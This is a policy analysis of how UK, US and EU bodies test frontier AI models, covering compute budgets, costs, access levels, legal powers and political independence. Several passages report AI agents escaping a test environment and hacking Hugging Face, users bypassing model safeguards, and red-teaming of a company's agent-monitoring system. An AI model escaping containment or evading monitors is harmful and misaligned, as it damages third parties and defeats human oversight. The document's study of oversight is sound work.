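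A government body can run an open-weight model on its own chips, on rented ones or through a hosting company. UK AISI did not use the Chinese developers' services when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Avoiding a developer's servers keeps the test questions away from the developer. To experiment on a model's weights, a body needs chips that it owns or rents.

### How the test budget changes the result

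In July 2026 UK AISI warned that tests run with too little computing power can make a model look less capable than it is (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). The evidence is in UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The researchers raised the token limit in stages instead of scoring each model once at a fixed limit, and measured how often models succeeded, how consistently, how many tokens they used and how hard a task they could solve.

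The institute raised its limit on short hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The researchers also estimated each model's "80% time horizon", the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The models were the same, so the whole difference came from how long the testers let them work.

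Tests with low token limits understate ability because longer tasks need more tokens. The institute found that when a task takes a human twice as long, an AI agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most like a real attack, and an agent may fail only because the tester stopped it too early.

A low token limit can also understate how fast models are improving, since newer models make better use of extra tokens. The institute had estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. Applying that difference to the earlier estimate would give a doubling time of about three months. A government relying on tests with the lower limit would overestimate how much time it had to prepare.

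Extra tokens bring diminishing returns. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern on its own tasks. It suggests finding the budget at which the cost per success, including failed attempts, is lowest. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it doesn't show the most a model can do, because a determined attacker might spend more.

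Large budgets don't help with every kind of test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind the July findings, compared the usual budgets for public benchmarks with much larger ones:

| Type of test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
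| Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The institute thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. In the hacking tests, models were also told when they had succeeded, though a real attacker would often know too. None of the benchmarks tested weapons knowledge specifically, so the results don't show whether biological and chemical tests need similarly large amounts of computing.

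Tests with small token budgets can still be useful for comparing models. In its study of open-weight models, UK AISI used 2.5 million tokens per attempt to match each one with the closed models it most resembled, and the matches stayed the same at 50 million. A body with little money could use such tests to track which models are ahead, but it shouldn't treat a low score as evidence that a model is safe.

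### What a test campaign costs

UK AISI has published enough prices to roughly estimate the cost of testing one new model's hacking ability. In March, a run on a short task with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models.

The third part of the example is a harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed 12 runs.

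| Test | Runs | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (96 tasks, five attempts each) | 480 | $10 | $4,800 |
| The Last Ones | 10 | $85 | $850 |
| Zero Energy | 12 | $168 | $2,016 |
| Whole campaign | 502 | | $7,666 |

The total is approximate because the prices come from different models and dates, and multiplying the median cost by the number of runs may not give the actual bill. A more cautious estimate would use $60 for every short task, just above the highest cost the institute recorded, and $429 for each Zero Energy run, the median for GPT-6 Astra. The campaign would then cost about $35,000.

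Testing 24 models a year, the number assumed in the earlier staffing example, would cost between $184,000 and $835,000. The higher figure is only about 1% of UK AISI's planned £60 million budget. But these estimates cover only tests of hacking ability, and they exclude red-teaming, experiments on model weights and the computers that host the simulated networks.

Staff cost much more than the runs. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. At IFP's American rate of $350,000 a year, one person working on it for that time would cost about $146,000, more than 70 times as much as the 12 runs. The real cost was probably higher, since the institute built the range with an outside security firm, SpecterOps.

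Computing could become a bigger expense as tests get longer. In July UK AISI described a model that had used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, a job that would take a human engineer weeks. At $85 per 100 million tokens, a run of that length would cost $850. Running 100 such tasks five times each would cost $425,000 per model. For 24 models the total would be $10.2 million, slightly more than the US centre's yearly appropriation.

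Falling prices will offset some of this. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, achieving the same performance on the $425,000 test would cost about $33,000 after one year. But evaluators have to test the newest models on the hardest tasks, so their total costs may not fall.

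### What each body can use

UK AISI has the clearest access to public computing. Its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was promised priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees the institute "dedicated compute access". Such access is valuable because researchers routinely ask for more time on Britain's public systems than is available.

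The largest of these machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,444 specialised AI chips, according to the UK government (2025). It ranked 11th in the world in November 2025, as the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* notes. The government plans to increase the whole resource's capacity twentyfold between 2025 and 2030.

The roadmap's summary does not specify how much of this UK AISI will get. For comparison, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lets outside projects apply for up to 1.4 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI. That equals about 160 chips running continuously for a year, or 3% of the machine. An allocation of that size would support substantial research on open models, but it wouldn't cover any runs on closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

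The US centre has a small budget, but the country has large public computing resources. In November 2025 the Energy Department's laboratories had the three most powerful supercomputers on the same world ranking. The centre can work with the department, but it has no automatic right to use these machines, which have other users. The fastest, El Capitan, mainly serves the nuclear weapons programme.

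For closed models, the centre's own budget matters more. IFP's model budget allows 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing. At that rate, about $680,000 of the centre's $10 million would go to computing. That would cover the hacking campaign for 24 models at the lower price but not at the higher one, and the same money would also have to pay for all the centre's other tests.

The AI Office could use Europe's public supercomputers to study open models. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, ranked fourth in the world in November 2025. The Office could use its power to evaluate a closed model through the provider's interface, and the provider would run the model. A contract with outside experts could also include the computing. This suits a regulator that tests only occasionally, but the Office would still need staff who could tell whether a contractor had set the token limit too low.

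There appear to be no public figures for how many chip-hours any of the three bodies uses, how much each spends on running closed models, or how much of that use developers provide for free. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the US centre or the AI Office has the resources to run tests as long as UK AISI's.

### Credits and free access from developers

A developer can reduce a public body's costs by giving it credits, which work like a prepaid account for using the developer's models. The largest British example is the package of up to £200 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit separate from UK AISI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access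 and technical support.

*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government is adding £100 million and the companies are due to provide up to two-thirds of the lab's announced resources, but in credits and access rather than cash. The lab can't pay biologists with credits, and it presumably can't spend OpenAI's credits on a competitor's model. The companies also set the prices that determine how much work the credits will buy.

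The lab can manage these problems because its job is not to test the companies' models. A testing body would face a more serious conflict of interest because it would depend on a company for the credits it needed to find faults in that company's products. If it could not afford to replace those credits, its managers would have a reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

UK AISI's published costs don't show who paid, so they can't be used to tell whether it depends on developers in this way. The figures for the open-weight study use advertised prices, and those for Zero Energy are estimates of model usage. At about $7,700 for a hacking campaign, the institute could easily pay for its own runs, but the US centre would find this harder as tests grew longer.

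Testers who paid the full price would still depend partly on the developer, which would control how fast and how often they could use the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, so 12 typical runs would take about 185 hours if done one after another. UK AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, at most 96 hours, so it must have done several runs at once. A developer could make its model look safer without refusing access by allowing only one run at a time or capping each run at 2.5 million tokens.

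## Checking access to models and legal powers

A government body with no legal right to demand a model can test only what the developer chooses to share. The version it receives also limits what it can conclude, because testing a chatbot with its safeguards on shows little about what the same model could do without them. Assessments of such a body should therefore consider its access to models, and any legal power to demand more, separately from its staff and budget.

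### Six levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public product. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain why it is a poor basis for testing. Safeguards hide the model's full abilities, and limits on how quickly customers can send questions may leave testers with too few results. Testers also can't discover any dangers until the public already has the model.

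An early version of a model lets evaluators find problems before release. It is most useful for attacking the safeguards, provided the developer has already added them. The released model may differ if the developer keeps training it after giving evaluators the early version.

A version of a model with its safeguards removed, often called a "helpful-only" model, answers requests that the finished product would refuse. Testers can use it to check whether a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is capable of doing so.

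All three levels are usually "black-box" access, meaning that testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. If 300 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer all fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, someone who made 10,000 attempts would get almost 100 dangerous answers.

With access to the weights, or to the model's internal calculations through an interface, evaluators can run stronger tests, such as retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities or searching its calculations for signs of deception. Even partial access helps, because testers can calculate the likelihood of a particular dangerous answer directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Without those probabilities, they would have to ask about 10,000 times to see an answer that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing. Black-box methods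 have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, according to Charnock and colleagues, and finding backdoors is one of the US centre's tasks.

Training records show what material a developer used and what it filtered out. Without them, an outsider cannot check the developer's claim that it removed, say, papers on dangerous viruses.

Access to models that a company uses internally is the hardest level to get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that governments cannot reliably tell which models companies use internally, what those models can do or whether staff follow the promised safety procedures. This matters more as companies use AI to build AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) warns that using AI this way could speed up progress so much that testers and safety researchers fall behind.

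In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests of OpenAI's public products would not have shown whether its internal test environments were secure.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, including to internal systems, staff and documents. METR, an independent evaluation group, tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

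METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but could not query the model involved. The heads of both companies have since promised to host such assessments. These evaluators don't work for governments, though the paper recommends taking serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

| Claim a developer might make | Lowest level of access needed to check it |
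|---|---|
| The product's safeguards are hard to break | Public product, or an early version if the check has to come before release |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Version with safeguards removed, preferably with permission to retrain it |
| The model has no backdoor | Weights or internal calculations, though no reliable test exists yet |
| The training data excluded dangerous material | Training records |
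| The company's own AI agents are under control | Internal models, monitoring systems and staff |

Evaluators also need enough time with a model. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. If the institute has 61 staff-weeks for each major model, as estimated earlier, it would need 61 people working on nothing else to fit that work into a week.

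Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model and stolen login details. Google supported their project and has an interest in its conclusions, but the risks are real. A developer can reduce them without refusing access by keeping the weights on its own servers or having testers work in its offices.

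### UK AISI: access by agreement

UK AISI has no legal power to obtain a model, and giving it that power would require legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. It relies on agreements with developers, who have sometimes given it far more access than the public has. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes voluntary work in 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI helped the British and American bodies test the companies' safeguards. In its own account of this work, UK AISI referred to "deep system access".

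Outsiders cannot easily tell how many developers are equally open. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament.

The institute's researchers do not learn how the leading companies train their models. They can measure what a model does, but they cannot check a developer's claims about its training data. They also have less information for deciding which hidden abilities to look for.

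### The White House request of September 2026

Events in September 2026 showed the weakness of voluntary access. On 9 September, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time. It had limited the new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to vetted American organisations. Other companies were still giving the institute early access. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the House of Commons.

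On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026).

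A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This has some logic, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in American networks before anyone had fixed them. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not previously kept UK AISI from testing models before launch, as it had done with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

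The White House made a request rather than a legal order, but Anthropic appears to have complied. The company said it was working with the government to extend access to American and foreign partners "as quickly as possible". OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear what OpenAI did. The three models launched on 22 September were already public when the story was published, and the institute could presumably use them as any customer could. It stood to lose early access and any special versions without safeguards.

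On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without going against the administration's wishes, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. By November the institute was testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's most restricted model, Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI had been without since at least 9 September, 32 days before the reported reversal.

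The institute had the same staff, budget and computers throughout. It lost access because a foreign government asked two companies to withhold their models, and Britain had no legal power to overrule them.

### The US centre: agreements without a duty to respond

The American centre also depends on voluntary agreements, though the White House request would have given US testers first access to new models. Transformer reported in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally required to heed the centre. Other agencies can therefore make decisions about a model without following its advice, as they did with Mythos and Fable.

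Outsiders can't easily check what the centre's testing agreements cover. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. The centre continued testing, so the removal doesn't show that the agreements ended.

The US government may be moving towards firmer rules on what information developers must provide. On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times mentioned no legal basis or penalty for this requirement, so it is unclear whether a company could refuse. Incident reports would reach the government only after something had gone wrong, and would not give the centre a model to test.

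### The AI Office's powers, in order

The EU has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph sets out the sequence in which the AI Office uses them. The Office can stop at any stage if the company resolves the problem.

The Office usually starts by requesting documents and other information. Even this is more than UK AISI can obtain, since it has no right to any record.

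It can then evaluate the model. Before asking for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

The Commission can then require the company to take measures, from reducing a risk to restricting or withdrawing the model. The company can offer commitments instead. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

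The Commission can also impose fines. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but this appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 of the AI Act lists those refusals alongside other breaches under the same 3% limit.

A developer does not need the Office's approval before releasing a model, so the Office will often act after Europeans have started using the model.

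### How the Office has used its powers

The EU AI Office reportedly sent its first formal information requests within a month. Nair (2026), in *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown*, says they went to more than 30 providers on 29 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One set of questions covered safety and security, and another covered copyright and transparency.

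This account deserves some caution because it comes from Forkast, a small outlet, and 29 August was a Saturday, an odd day for the Commission to send formal letters. If the report is right, the Office chose to supervise routinely instead of waiting for a failure, and its staff would have had more than 30 sets of answers to read.

There is better evidence that the Office was interested in the escaped agents. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. The investigation was apparently preliminary, because on 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings were still to come.

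Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The incidents affected Hugging Face and three other companies. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that proceedings could open in December, but the decision might slip to January.

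As of early December, the Office had asked questions and received answers, but there is no public sign that it had evaluated a model under its new powers, required a company to change one or imposed a fine. This pace is not unusually slow. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, but issued no fines in the first year. Christoph notes that the team enforcing that law was larger and had years of experience from competition cases.

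### Does the AI Act cover internal testing?

The planned cases may depend on whether the Act applies to what happens inside a developer's test environment. Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. OpenAI's agents escaped during cybersecurity tests, so a company could argue that the whole incident falls outside the Act.

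The same article says that the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", so the exclusion could fail to apply here because the agents reached real companies' computers. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

Article 55 is a stronger argument because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing those models, as well as from selling or using them. If the exclusion covered everything before release, the reference to development would have little effect. OpenAI and Anthropic also already have models on the European market, and the Office can ask whether their safety procedures for those models work.

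The answer may therefore depend on which models escaped. The Office has a good case if they were versions of models that the companies had released or were preparing to release, but a weaker one if they were research prototypes that were never released. OpenAI could also point out that its incident happened in July, before the enforcement powers began, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

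No court has ruled on the question. If a court accepted the companies' reading, the Office would have no clear power over the models that outsiders know least about.

### Skill without power, and power with fewer specialists

| Level of access | UK AISI | US centre | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early version | By agreement, interrupted in September 2026 | By agreement | No general right before a model reaches the market |
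| Safeguards removed | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Can request it as part of an evaluation |
| Weights | Open-weight models only, unless a developer agrees | Open-weight models only, unless a developer agrees | Can request technical access, including source code |
| Training records | Not told how leading models are trained | No right to them | Can demand documents and summaries |
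| Internal models | No right to them | No right to them | Disputed |

UK AISI and the AI Office have almost opposite weaknesses. Suppose a developer says its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. UK AISI has the tests and specialists to check that claim, but unless the developer hands over the model, its technical staff of about 100 have to wait for the public release.

The AI Office can demand a developer's test results once its model is on the EU market, but the Office's staff have to notice if the developer stopped testing too early or used weak questions. If they are overstretched, they could accept a long report that leaves out the most important test. The Office's safety unit has just over 40 people. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

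The British arrangement probably produces better knowledge of what models can do as long as developers cooperate, but the European one is more useful when a company refuses. The Office's weakness is also easier to fix than UK AISI's lack of legal powers, because the Office can hire specialists or appoint outside experts, though few people are qualified to assess frontier models.

### The case for voluntary access and the case for compulsion

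Voluntary access is quick because a developer can share a model as soon as both sides agree, without a formal request, structured dialogue or appeal. The institute can also change its tests as it learns more about the model, instead of working from a lawyer-approved list of questions.

The better argument for voluntary access is probably that it encourages candour. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may fear that outside assessments could uncover misconduct and create legal risks. A company has more reason to show an unfinished model or an embarrassing failure to a body that will help fix the problem than to one that can fine it. But a company that shares voluntarily can also choose what to leave out.

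Compulsory access would cover companies that don't want to cooperate and would continue after a change of management. It would also let the government choose the level of access. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* reports that one peer in the House of Lords called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" because UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5 before launch and Anthropic had released the model anyway. But the institute has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a rule against releasing any model with a known gap would have blocked them all. A power to delay releases would need a test of how serious a gap must be to justify a delay.

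The Hugging Face incident makes a stronger case. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the incident. Westminster Brief recorded a minister answering a similar question in Parliament by pointing to existing rules that apply to AI "at the point of use". Such rules do little about an agent that escapes from a developer's own tests before any customer has used it.

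The power to compel access also has geographical limits. Britain or the EU can make access a condition of selling a model in its market, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so neither UK AISI with new powers nor the AI Office with its existing ones could easily have demanded access to it in September. The United States has the most direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it has not given its testing centre the power to compel them to provide access.

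## Checking leadership, independence and the use of findings

A government body can have skilled staff, enough money and early access to models, and still have no effect. Politicians may remove its director, stop it from publishing its results, or make decisions about a model without its advice. The American centre had all three problems in 2026.

Outsiders can check for such problems without seeing a body's private work:

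| Problem | Signs to look for |
|---|---|
| Leaders are insecure | Directors leave within months, officials give conflicting reasons, or an acting head stays for a long time |
| Someone else controls publication | Reports stop while testing continues, or web pages disappear without explanation |
| Decision-makers ignore the findings | Officials cite no test results when they announce a decision, or leave the body's staff out of important meetings |

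Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A director may resign for private reasons, and a body may withhold a report because it would help hackers. Innocent explanations are less likely when several signs appear in the same year.

### A director removed and a web page deleted

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, then called CAISI. The White House had him removed four days into the job, according to Transformer. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon because it had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology.

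The Commerce Department gave a milder account in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, saying it had "decided to move in a different direction" and had selected Chris Fall, a former head of science at the Energy Department. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still being onboarded at the time.

Burns would have had a conflict of interest when the centre tested Anthropic's models, but he could have stayed out of those tests. That would not have resolved the reported objection, which was to his former employer's dispute with the government. Other specialists from frontier companies now have reason to wonder how long a job at the centre would last.

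On 5 May the centre announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. The page was gone by 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Commerce Department and the White House did not respond to Reuters' questions.

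Officials were arguing at the time about who should test AI models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) reports that one person involved called it a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department and national security aides. Lawfare reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a new testing centre under the director of national intelligence. The dispute might explain why the page disappeared, but there is no direct evidence for this.

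### The halt to published assessments

In June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The officials described this as a pause while agencies implemented the executive order, and expected the centre to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays these details.

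There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how well a model can hack could help attackers, and the order had just created a classified process for measuring that ability. But the centre could have published a summary without the dangerous details. The order also gave agencies only until 1 August to set up the new arrangements, so a pause for that purpose should have been short.

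Ted Budd, the Republican senator who had asked the White House to let the centre continue its work, also wanted it to publish again. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he pointed out that the centre's public reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. A classified report could not have helped most of those businesses.

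The Associated Press report on ABC News in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research now looks too broad. NIST has disclosed the centre's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and the centre issued draft guidance on uplift studies in November. But the centre does not appear to have resumed publishing its own assessments of leading American models. Outsiders can check whether the halt has ended by seeing whether NIST meets its target of four evaluation reports in 2027.

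### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the version for the general public, Fable 5. Lutnick's letter covered all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, and Anthropic took both models offline. He told the company that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

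The immediate trigger was a warning from Amazon that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

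The centre had some involvement. Transformer reports that its staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and that officials briefed Fall on what the model could do. Fall then held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration. But nobody from the centre is on Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the discussions, which Transformer repeats. Those listed include Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross and several White House aides.

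On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that suitable safeguards were in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time. Four days later he withdrew all the controls, citing an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, according to FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

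The bureau evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong people. Whether Anthropic had repaired the safeguards was a separate question, which the centre was better placed to answer. The centre may have advised on this privately, but Lutnick's published explanation gives no sign of it, so nobody outside the government can tell whether test results affected either decision. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile".

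The US government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similarly, but without a legal order. In late June, Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. At first, only government-approved organisations could use the model.

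The administration lifted the limits in early July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official then denied having given OpenAI a "green light", on the grounds that companies do not need permission to release models. If there was no formal decision, officials did not have to give reasons or explain what evidence they had used. This makes informal pressure harder to check than export controls, which were at least recorded in letters.

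Cabinet secretaries may reasonably overrule technical advisers on security and trade. But the centre's findings seem to have had little influence, even though it had tested Anthropic's model in time.

### Fall's resignation and the move towards the White House

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when it told Mitchell that Fall would be "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the centre.

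The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press reported on 8 November that Raman was still acting director. Raman also has to run the whole of NIST, so the centre has only a part-time leader.

In October the White House took more control of AI policy. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", with a task force that had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House was reported a week later. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary, according to Reuters.

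The same report suggests that the White House already had a large say in the centre's work. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when Burns lost the job.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether the three formal transfers went ahead. On 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would temporarily replace the cyber director, one of the planned supervisors, until the Senate confirmed a new director. If the plan survives, some of the centre's leaders could answer to the head of the intelligence agencies, which is close to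 what Cairncross had proposed in May.

### Two views of the White House link

Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. They fear that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

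The events of June lend some support to the hopeful view. The people who decided what to do about Mythos and GPT-5.6 worked in or near the White House, and most of the centre's staff did not. Moving the staff closer could help their findings reach those people before they make a decision.

But Cairncross's office, one of the two that would supervise them, had also helped stop the centre from publishing. A private report to the White House is useful only if officials act on it, because Congress, other governments and customers can't respond to findings they haven't seen. The link could therefore give the centre more influence inside the government but make it less useful to everyone else.

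There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. In June, OpenAI called for the government to strengthen the centre, which doesn't fit the fear that the industry wants it weaker. But OpenAI risks little by supporting a body that cannot compel it to do anything, and a company may prefer one federal tester to several.

The best evidence for the hopeful view would be officials explaining how they had used the centre's tests to make a decision. A permanent director with relevant expertise and a return to regular reports would also help. More money alone would not be enough, because a larger centre could still work mostly in secret.

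### UK AISI: close to ministers by design

A testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish, as UK AISI does. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she could take findings directly from the testers to the prime minister. Transformer also says the institute has more influence than its American counterpart, partly because it works with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

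That link weakened in autumn 2026. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". It made the announcement the day before news broke that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute. This was a bad time to lose a full-time adviser, though there is no sign that the two events were connected.

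The change was more orderly than those in Washington. The government announced it in advance, gave a reason and kept Leung in a senior role. The institute's leadership changed again in September 2025, when the former GCHQ official became interim director. An interim appointment is a reason to watch for further turnover, but not a sign of political interference.

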